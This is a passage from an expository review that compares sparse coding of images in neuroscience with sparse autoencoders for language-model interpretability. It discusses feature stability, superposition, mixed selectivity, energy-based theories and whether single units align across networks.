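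Yun and colleagues still calculated the coefficients step by step, as Olshausen and Field had, whereas sparse autoencoders calculate them in one pass. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on their uses, early autoencoders of this kind learned directly from images such as handwritten digits and found features like edges. In 2023 two groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements from 8 billion activity patterns, and many of these elements responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script.

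Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to describe what each element responded to, then measured how well the description predicted its activity on other text. In the early layers, the elements scored far higher than single units, random directions or the components found by older statistical methods. By layer 4, one of those methods, independent component analysis, did about as well, and in the final layer the elements' advantage had almost disappeared.

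*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied sparse coding to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million elements. In each, fewer than 300 elements were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. One element responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the dictionary was trained only on text. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the elements never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

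### The same model with a faster encoder

Here is how the 1996 model of vision compares with the autoencoders for Claude.

| | Vision model (1996) | Sparse autoencoder (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | patches of photographs, 256 pixels each | activity in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Dictionary | 192 small images | up to 34 million directions in the space of activities |
| Penalty | a function of each coefficient, such as its absolute value | each coefficient times the length of its element |
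| Coefficients | positive or negative | zero or positive |
| Inference | many small steps for each patch | one pass through an encoder |
| A coefficient stands for | the activity of a neuron | the strength of a feature |

The length in the penalty does the job of Olshausen and Field's rescaling. The important difference is in the inference. The encoder computes each coefficient as

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

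where $x$ is the activity, $w_i$ a set of weights and $b_i$ usually a negative number that acts as a threshold. No coefficient depends on any other, so active elements can't inhibit the ones they overlap with, as they do in the vision model.

The dictionary of three elements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), shows what is lost when an encoder replaces iterative inference. All three elements match the input (1, 1), with strengths of 1, 1 and 1.41. Using these strengths as coefficients would give a reconstruction of (2, 2), twice the input. Iterative inference ends with coefficients of 0, 0 and 1.41, which reconstruct the input exactly. An encoder that uses the dictionary elements as its weights needs a threshold of at least 1 to set the first two coefficients to zero. Subtracting 1 from every strength leaves the third at 0.41, which gives a reconstruction of only (0.29, 0.29). The third element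 could have its own lower threshold, but below 0.71 it would also respond to (1, 0).

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder to the dictionary in this way, whereas Templeton and colleagues let the encoder learn its own weights, which helps. Suppose the encoder weights are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1.41, 1.41), and only the third element has a threshold, set at 1.41.

| Input | Iterative inference | Encoder tied to the dictionary | Encoder with its own weights |
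|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1.41 | 0, 0, 0.41 | 0, 0, 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0.71 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The weight of −1 builds some of the inhibition into the encoder. But the threshold is fixed, while the right amount of inhibition depends on the input, so the encoder misses a fainter version of a pattern it encodes exactly at full brightness. In real autoencoders, the encoder weights also seem to differ from the dictionary elements. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reports that in an autoencoder he trained, the median cosine between a feature's encoder weights and its dictionary element was only 0.5.

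Newer "TopK" autoencoders avoid the shrinking by keeping the $k$ largest coefficients at full size and setting the rest to zero. They can still count part of the input twice. For the input (1, 0.5), the right coefficients are 0.5 for the first element and 0.71 for the third, but a tied encoder that keeps the two largest matches gives 1 and 1.06.

Bricken and colleagues knew that they were using a weak method and gave two reasons for it. It can handle billions of activity patterns, and a stronger method might recover features that the network itself can't access. Finding the sparsest exact solution is computationally intractable in general, so the network can't be doing that, and an encoder resembles the network's own layers. This is a good argument for a network with one layer. In a network with dozens, the later layers can together do much more than one pass, so the encoder might be too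 weak instead. The gap could be large in principle. In the theoretical models that Shi and colleagues survey, a purely linear readout of every combination of active features needs a number of units that grows nearly as the square of the number active. With sparse optimisation it only has to grow in proportion, apart from a logarithmic factor. (An encoder with thresholds is more powerful than a linear readout but simpler than sparse optimisation.)

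### From modelling images to identifying features

Olshausen and Field's dictionary modeled images, and researchers could check it against neurons that physiologists had already measured. Templeton and colleagues remark in a footnote that neurons used to be the hidden factors that explained the data, whereas now the activity of neurons is the data and features are the hidden factors. Nobody has an independent list of those features to compare with the dictionary.

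Researchers differ in how much they claim about features. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the network has unknown "ground truth network features" and want a dictionary element close to each one. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description.

The stronger claim requires the recovery to be unique. Olshausen and Field didn't need this, since two runs that produced different sets of edge filters would both have predicted neurons tuned to edges. But if someone claims that a network has a feature for, say, flattery, a second run that doesn't find it is a problem.

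It also requires the network to use the features, which the autoencoder's training can't establish because it uses only the activity in one layer. The three-element dictionary shows how training could find a feature the network doesn't use, even with perfect inference. If (1, 0) stands for the word "the" and (0, 1) for a physics text, and the network represents these separately, then "the" in a physics text is (1, 1). The correct description uses the first two elements, but the penalty is smaller for the third alone. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts, which is a local code in Thorpe's sense, and they considered that the penalty might be responsible. They think the network does represent some of these combinations, because doing so would let it predict the next word more precisely.

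The best evidence that a model uses a feature comes from changing the feature and watching the output. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature for apostrophes, the main effect was that "s" became less likely as the next token. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for flattery to five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" that they were "an unmatched genius". In most of their case studies, directions found by subtracting the activity for contrasting examples didn't steer the model as intended, even where the features did. So the features clearly affect what the model writes. It is less clear whether the model normally uses each one as a separate variable, since it never reaches five times the maximum by itself.

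### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested directly whether the learned features are unique. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder weights and the dictionary elements both gave the same pairing with a cosine of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

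The runs shared 42 per cent of their features. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. Features found in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

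Arora and colleagues had also rerun their method from different random starts, and they used the substantial overlap between runs to choose a dictionary of 2,000 elements. Size probably explains much of the difference between their result and Paulo and Belrose's, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. The method also matters, since autoencoders with the older penalty on absolute values were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier work on GPT-2 with that penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent of features in both runs.

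Defenders can cite Bricken and colleagues' comparison of two separately trained transformers. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its best match in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for single units. Features therefore matched better across the two networks than units did, though part of the gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each unit had only 512.

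Some of the instability may come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B model with a dictionary for the same model trained on 500 million tokens. Of the features learned from 5 million tokens, 2 per cent had a strict match in that dictionary, compared with 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million. But more data can't be the whole remedy, because Paulo and Belrose found instability even with 8 billion tokens.

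The most interesting reply is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in a new run. Ghosh and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and that they lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur. Two runs may therefore represent the same few dimensions with different axes. If so, the disagreement between runs is much less damaging to the method as a whole, but those axes can't each be a feature of the network, and that part of the dictionary has to be analysed in groups of features.

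### Dictionaries that stay close to random

The dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed Gemma's activity almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, although the two shared hardly any features by the strict test. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is the right one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took this further by assigning each dictionary element a random direction and keeping its cosine with that direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training.

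| Test | Fully trained | Held near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a written description in predicting when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature in detecting a concept, such as positive reviews | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests. In the last test, a successful edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French.

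These results are less damaging than they look, because a cosine of 0.8 still lets an element turn 37 degrees from its starting direction. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the constrained elements could line up with real features far better than random ones would.

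When Korznikov and colleagues froze the dictionary elements completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, so learning the directions clearly helps. But the frozen dictionary detected concepts as well as the trained one in at least one setting, so that test provides almost no evidence about whether the directions are right. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. The researchers describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

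They also tested autoencoders on artificial activity that they built from 3,200 known, random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The three other designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

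This test may be harder than the real problem. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed is $k \log(n/k)$, up to a constant factor. That is about 101 for the artificial data, which have 100. If Gemma has as many features as the dictionary ($n = 73{,}728$) and $k = 160$ are active at once, it needs about 980 and has 2,304. But extra dimensions don't make a rare feature appear more often in the training data, and Templeton and colleagues thought that even their 34 million dictionary elements were probably orders of magnitude too few to cover all the features in Claude.

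## Is a polysemantic neuron the same thing as a mixed-selective one?

Researchers build sparse autoencoders because so many units in artificial networks are polysemantic. Physiologists had already spent years studying neurons that respond to mixtures of task variables, and some researchers think both groups found the same thing. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) states that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses "mixed selectivity" for any neuron, biological or artificial, that represents several unrelated features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes the slightly weaker claim that the two notions are similar.

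There is a reasonable case that polysemantic and mixed-selective neurons are the same thing, because they respond in similar ways. In both fields, a researcher tries to label one unit with a single thing and fails, although a weighted sum over many units still recovers what the label was supposed to capture. But the units might respond this way for quite different reasons.

### More features than neurons

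The best-known explanation of polysemantic units is feature superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks trained on artificial data, so that they knew what the features were:

1. Make a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The features are sparse if $S$ is close to 1.
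2. Compress the list to $m$ numbers, with $m < n$, by computing $h = Wx$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$.
3. Reconstruct the list as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Train $W$ and $b$ to make the squared error small, giving more weight to some features than to others.

With 20 features and five dimensions, a network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

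Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a network stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each 0 or 1, in a single dimension. The network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$ and reads the features back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

| Features present | $h$ | Readout of the first | Readout of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
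| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is wrong only when both features are present. If each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the share of each feature's variance that the readout explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 75 per cent for $p = 0.2$ and 99 per cent for $p = 0.01$. Without the ReLU, the readout can only be a multiple of $h$ plus a constant. Each feature contributes half the variance of $h$, so a linear readout explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

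Overlap greatly reduces error when features are rare. If the network instead stored the first feature perfectly and treated the second as always absent, its average squared error would be $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the overlapping code. At $p = 0.01$, the overlapping code's error is 50 times smaller.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the next case with colours. Red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture of at most two of these colours. But a dark red and a salmon pink that contains all three colours share the same point, so no readout can tell them apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that, with $d$ neurons and $n$ features, a thresholding readout can identify the active features in nearly every random input if there are at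 most on the order of $d/\log n$ of them. For it to work on every possible input, the number must stay around $\sqrt{d}$, even with well-arranged directions. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

Feature superposition doesn't make every unit polysemantic. According to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), many features get either a dimension to themselves or none, depending on their importance.

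### A rotation is enough

A network can have polysemantic neurons without feature superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two because polysemanticity is an observation and feature superposition is one explanation of it. The simplest example starts with two features that have a neuron each and rotates both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron's activation then depends on both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features aren't in superposition.

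| Features present | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Second only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features. But the two feature directions are still orthogonal, and there are still only two features in two dimensions. A linear readout can therefore recover both features exactly, by taking the sum and the difference of the two activities and multiplying each by 0.71.

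How often this happens in practice probably depends on the layer. In the toy networks, the numbers in $h$ go straight to the readout, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change the network's output. The same is true of word vectors. But most neurons have their own activation function, and a ReLU would turn the −0.71 in the table into zero. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the compressed layer, many units became dedicated to single features, though more became polysemantic as the features got sparser. Rotation therefore explains mixed coordinates in a word vector better than it explains mixed neurons with a ReLU.

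The rotation also weakens some of the evidence for feature superposition in brains. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports directions in image classifiers that are easier to interpret than single neurons. It reaches largely the same conclusions for three sets of brain recordings and takes this as a sign that the brain might use superposition. But a rotated code would also have directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) goes further and uses mixed selectivity to justify its assumption that neural systems operate in superposition, but rotation could produce mixed selectivity too. The paper does acknowledge, however, that V1 cells and face cells have similar tuning across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features have dedicated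 neurons.

### Accidents, calculations and shared words

Networks can also end up with polysemantic units by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, whose subtitle calls the phenomenon mixed selectivity. Their toy network had at least as many neurons as features, and they penalised its total activity. The penalty drives each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one that happened to respond to it most strongly before training. For any two features, this is the same neuron with probability $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. In about half of these cases the two features have opposite signs, and the neuron can keep both, as $h$ does in the one-dimensional example.

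With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, this predicts about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and about four in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range followed the formula fairly closely. However, the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not hurt the network's performance. If the features sometimes occurred together, training might well put them on separate neurons.

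*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives another reason why features can share neurons even when there are neurons to spare: overlapping codes far outnumber non-overlapping ones. Suppose each of two features uses two neurons out of four. Of the 36 possible assignments, 6 give the features separate neurons and 24 have them share exactly one. If training settles on any code that works, that code will usually have some overlap.

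Some units look polysemantic because the network's task requires a mixture. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right].$$

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes training four neurons to multiply two inputs, $x$ and $y$. The network learned an approximation of this kind. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, although four neurons leave plenty of room for two inputs. A physiologist would call the same neurons nonlinearly mixed. This is the clearest case in which the two terms describe the same thing for the same reason.

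In language models, researchers may also mistake a shared word for a shared concept. A unit that fires for both a lender and a riverside might just be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, using 407 words with several meanings and nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In every model, activity was more similar within the pairs that shared a word. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity between activity patterns was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

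The effect persisted in sparse autoencoders, where 18 to 36 per cent of active features responded about equally to two meanings of the same word. But shared word forms explain only a modest share of polysemantic units. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for word forms in GPT-2, an early language model, they reclassified 6.5 per cent of the units flagged as polysemantic in one layer, and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 units most specific to each word.

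One of their examples, an autoencoder feature, also fits their explanation badly. It responded alike to different meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can't stand for the form of any one word. A unit that responds to "bank" in every sense is localist for words and polysemantic only for meanings, so whether it counts as polysemantic depends on which of the two sets is specified.

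*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several of these causes as competing hypotheses. Shi and colleagues (September 2026) add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

### What the mixing is for

Shi and colleagues also argue that feature superposition and mixed selectivity meet different needs. The main differences are as follows.

| | Feature superposition | Nonlinear mixed selectivity |
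|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to | several features, often unrelated | a combination of task variables |
| The mixing gives | room for more features than neurons | more ways to divide the conditions into groups |
| Variables active at once | a few out of very many | all of them, on every trial |
| The readout has to | recover each feature | sort the conditions into two groups |
| Usual measurement | inputs that activate the unit most, or a learned dictionary | responses to every combination of a few variables |

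In the theory of feature superposition, neurons mix features because there are too few neurons to give each feature its own. The theory of mixed selectivity assumes plenty of neurons, but if they are all pure or linearly mixed, their activity has too few dimensions, however many neurons there are. Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys faced only 24 conditions, so a shortage of neurons can't be why the recorded cells mixed the task's variables.

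The two theories also put the nonlinearity in different places. Each number in $h = Wx$ is a weighted sum of the features, so a unit in the toy network has only linear mixed selectivity. According to Elhage and colleagues, adding a ReLU to the compressed units hardly changes this. When the units also had an adjustable bias, training raised it until the ReLU had no effect. Linear mixing fails on the exclusive-or problem, which requires the neurons themselves to respond nonlinearly.

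Polysemanticity and nonlinear mixing don't imply each other. The unit $h = f_1 - f_2$ is polysemantic because it responds to two features, but it mixes them linearly and gives 0 both when neither is present and when both are. A conjunction cell, which fires only when both features are present, mixes them nonlinearly and separates those two cases. It is silent for either feature alone, so it responds to only one thing, the combination, and is not polysemantic.

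(A network can still get the exclusive-or from $h$ by adding $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the earlier table. But this only moves the nonlinear step to the next layer.)

The readouts are similar, since the linear classifiers that Rigotti's group used compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and the toy network's ReLU does roughly the same. Orhan and Ma's setup differs more. They found that mixing usually makes the original quantities harder to recover, but they considered linear, unbiased estimators, which can't use a threshold to cut off small interference, and their mixing weights couldn't be negative. Their result is therefore no evidence that feature superposition is harmful when features are sparse and the readout has a threshold.

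The theories also make opposite predictions about what should share a neuron. Feature superposition works best for things that rarely occur together, whereas a conjunction cell for things that never occur together would be useless. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks tended to overlap features that never occurred together and, if there was room, to give orthogonal directions to features that always occurred together. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of two topics that could share dimensions because they rarely occur together.

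Someone who thinks polysemanticity and mixed selectivity are the same phenomenon can reply that a monkey does much more in its life than one laboratory task. Each rule or object it deals with matters only rarely, and together these rules and objects may well outnumber the neurons in the area. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by recording the same neurons during many unrelated tasks. But it would explain only why a neuron takes part in several tasks, not why it responds to a particular combination of variables within one task.

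### How to tell them apart

The usual measurements can't settle this question because each field's evidence needs to be supplemented with the other's. People who study language models often look at the inputs that activate a unit most. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe about 307,000 units of GPT-2. A short description captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 per cent. But a failed description doesn't show that a unit has several clear meanings, since it may have none. A successful description can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent themes among the top inputs for random directions about as often as for trained units.

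Physiologists instead present every combination of a few variables, which shows whether the variables' effects on a neuron's response simply add up. This doesn't show how the neuron responds to the thousands of things they didn't test.

The "multiplex" units of Plaut and McClelland, which respond to unrelated things, come closer to polysemantic units than mixed-selective neurons do. Like "polysemantic", the term describes a unit's responses but not their cause. Plaut and McClelland attributed these responses to the task rather than a shortage of units. A unit adds up weighted inputs, so it tends to respond alike to similar patterns. This tendency weakens when similar inputs need different outputs, as with words and faces, because the weights then have to grow large enough to override the similarity.

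The word "unrelated" excludes some popular examples. The neuron that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow isn't clearly multiplex, because the two are co-stars, though Ivanitskiy and colleagues take it as evidence that neurons represent several concepts. Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction for artificial networks. The days of the week may share dimensions because they are related, in which case the overlap represents their order and isn't just a way to save space.

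Plaut and McClelland's example, a hippocampal cell that fires in different places in two similar environments, is a better match for a polysemantic unit. A rat is never in both environments at once, so the cell can represent a place in each without ambiguity, as long as other cells indicate which environment the rat is in. Feature superposition predicts this kind of sharing, but to confirm superposition you would also have to show that the population represents more recoverable features than it has neurons.

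A neuron can be both polysemantic and mixed-selective. It might respond to several unrelated features because the layer has fewer neurons than features, and also pass their sum through a threshold, so that its response to one feature depends on whether another is present. To show this, you would need to vary the features in combination, as physiologists do, and count how many features can be recovered from the whole layer.

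## Which findings about brains carry over to artificial networks?

A finding about brains should hold for an artificial network if the network shares the conditions that produced it. Some findings depend on how experimenters sample stimuli, some on the energy each spike uses, and some on neurons dying and brains never ceasing to learn. Trained networks meet a few of these conditions but clearly not others.

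### Judging a unit by a few inputs

A concept cell that responds to 50 of the 10,000 things a person knows will usually fire to only one of 100 random pictures, if it fires to any, so it can seem more selective than it is. The same arithmetic applies to artificial units. A researcher can show a network millions of inputs, but many studies then look only at the few that activated a unit most, which can also make the unit seem too selective.

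In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a unit in BERT, an early language model, can depend on the text used to study it. They used 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a unit and read the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. On the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events, and in the novels they described people taking things from pockets and cases.

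Two people then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both judges found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one unit | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is an arbitrarily weighted sum of the 768 numbers, so nobody would expect it to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of BERT's space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. Sentences from each source also occupy their own part of the space, so the topic changes with the source. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

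A coherent theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for that theme. But units may do no better than random directions only in this kind of layer. Its 768 numbers don't each pass through an activation function, so, as with word vectors, there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with one of them. Units that do have a ReLU might do better than random directions.

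Full access to a network's inputs lets researchers also study a unit's weaker responses and repeat the test on other text. Bolukbasi's group split each unit's values into five bands and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single source, 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency across the bands, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs had a steady trend in all four sources, but this is still far more than chance would produce, so some units do have a stable relation to particular words. However, more than nine in ten of the trends found in one source failed in at least one of the others, so testing a unit on many inputs of the same kind is not enough to show that a trend is general.

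### Why energy might favour one variable per neuron

A spike costs energy, and a firing rate can't be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that these two facts can push each neuron towards representing a single variable. They assume that neuron $j$ fires at a weighted sum of independent variables, each ranging from $-a$ to $a$, plus a baseline $b_j$ that keeps the rate from going below zero. If energy is the average squared firing rate, then

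$$\text{energy} = \sum_j \text{Var}(z_j) + \sum_j b_j^2, \qquad b_j = a \sum_k |M_{jk}|,$$

where $z_j$ is the neuron's rate and $M_{jk}$ the weight it gives to variable $k$. The total variance is fixed, so that the population can't save energy by falling silent. Only the baselines can then make a difference. Squaring $b_j$ produces terms such as $|M_{j1}||M_{j2}|$, which disappear only if each neuron gives weight to just one variable.

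The baseline has to be this high because independent variables sometimes all take their worst values together. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when they never do. For two variables $x$ and $y$, we can compare a pure code, with one neuron for each, with a mixed code whose neurons follow $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$.

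| Equally common values of $(x, y)$ | Baseline, pure | Energy, pure | Baseline, mixed | Energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |

The variables are uncorrelated in both rows. But in the second row they never reach their extremes together, so the mixed neurons can have a lower baseline and mixing requires less activity. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' tests, removing a single data point from a corner turned a pure code into a mixed one.

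This could resolve a conflict between two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the rodent entorhinal cortex that fire at places forming a hexagonal lattice. In one experiment the cells continued to encode only place when the researchers introduced rewards, while in the other the lattice bent towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues point out that every combination of place and reward remained possible in the first experiment, whereas the rewards in the second stayed in fixed places for the day. When they trained networks on a similar task, separate neurons encoded place and reward as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but neurons mixed the two when all the rooms had fixed rewards.

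They also describe how pure neurons can look mixed. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented one object. But an experimenter who knew of only two objects would find that the neurons for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of those two. This warning applies fully to artificial networks, because nobody has a list of the variables they represent either.

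The energy argument has a serious gap. In a correction to their paper, Whittington and colleagues limit the proof to neurons without a threshold, and give a counterexample with four neurons that have one. With $u$ and $v$ for the sum and difference above, the neurons fire at $\max(0,u)$, $\max(0,-u)$, $\max(0,v)$ and $\max(0,-v)$. They need no baseline, and although each one depends on both variables, together they use half the energy of the best code without thresholds. A pure code built the same way from $x$ and $y$ uses exactly as much energy, because $u^2 + v^2 = x^2 + y^2$, so minimising energy gives no reason to prefer either code.

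For neurons with thresholds, the support therefore comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks with penalties on activity and weights, and these networks separated independent variables, although only in the later layers when the data were nonlinear. Real neurons also may not keep their baseline firing as low as possible. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that baseline firing may protect cells from a build-up of ions, although it uses energy.

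Artificial networks usually have only some of these constraints. A ReLU keeps activity from going negative, though many language models now use activation functions that let some negative values through. The bigger difference is that a silent unit saves no energy on ordinary hardware, where multiplying by zero takes as much work as multiplying by any other number. Dorrell and colleagues suggest weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, as the counterpart of the energy that connections use. But their theory attributes the separation of variables to a penalty on activity, which ordinary training usually lacks. In Whittington and colleagues' simplest networks, leaving out any one of the three constraints (on sign, activity or weights) led to mixed neurons.

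The theory also assumes more neurons than variables. If a language model has more features than units, no linear code can give each feature its own unit, whatever the energy cost. The condition on ranges is less of an obstacle. A feature that is either present or absent takes its lowest value when absent, and two rare features are often absent together, which favours pure units.

The theory therefore doesn't predict mostly pure units in an ordinary language model, so the polysemantic units found there don't count against it. It is more relevant to concept cells. Whittington and colleagues extended it to categories and concluded that each category should have its own neurons, but only if a later stage reads it out.

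### Do the axes of single units matter?

A ReLU also makes the individual units special, because it acts on each of them separately. Paul Smolensky made this argument in 1986 in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. You can describe a network by the activity of its units or by patterns over them, such as the sum and difference of two units, and the rules are equally simple either way if the network is linear, but not if it is nonlinear. Suppose two units have the values (1, −1) on one input and (0, 0) on another. Their sum is 0 both times. After a ReLU the values are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the sums are 1 and 0. To predict the new sum you also need the old difference, whereas each unit's new value depends only on its own old value.

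The argument applies to brains, since neurons have thresholds, and to most layers of artificial networks, though not to vectors like BERT's 768 numbers. But it doesn't imply that single units have meanings, or that two networks trained on the same task will have matching units, since they could represent the same information along arbitrarily different axes.

The axes that networks use to represent information don't seem to be arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) introduces a measure that matches the units of one network to those of another without allowing rotation, and reports that units in different networks align better than chance, even across architectures. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained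 on the same kind of input. They report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring, and help networks generalise under biologically realistic constraints. The match between brains and networks fits the finding that some monkey face cells align with single units of a β-VAE.

This is probably the best evidence that single units in brains and artificial networks have something in common. It also answers the suspicion that experimenters find face or place cells only because those categories matter to people, since they don't matter to the networks. But alignment better than chance can still be weak. In the largest Pythia models that Dravid and colleagues compared, only 5 per cent of units had a mutual best match in another model.

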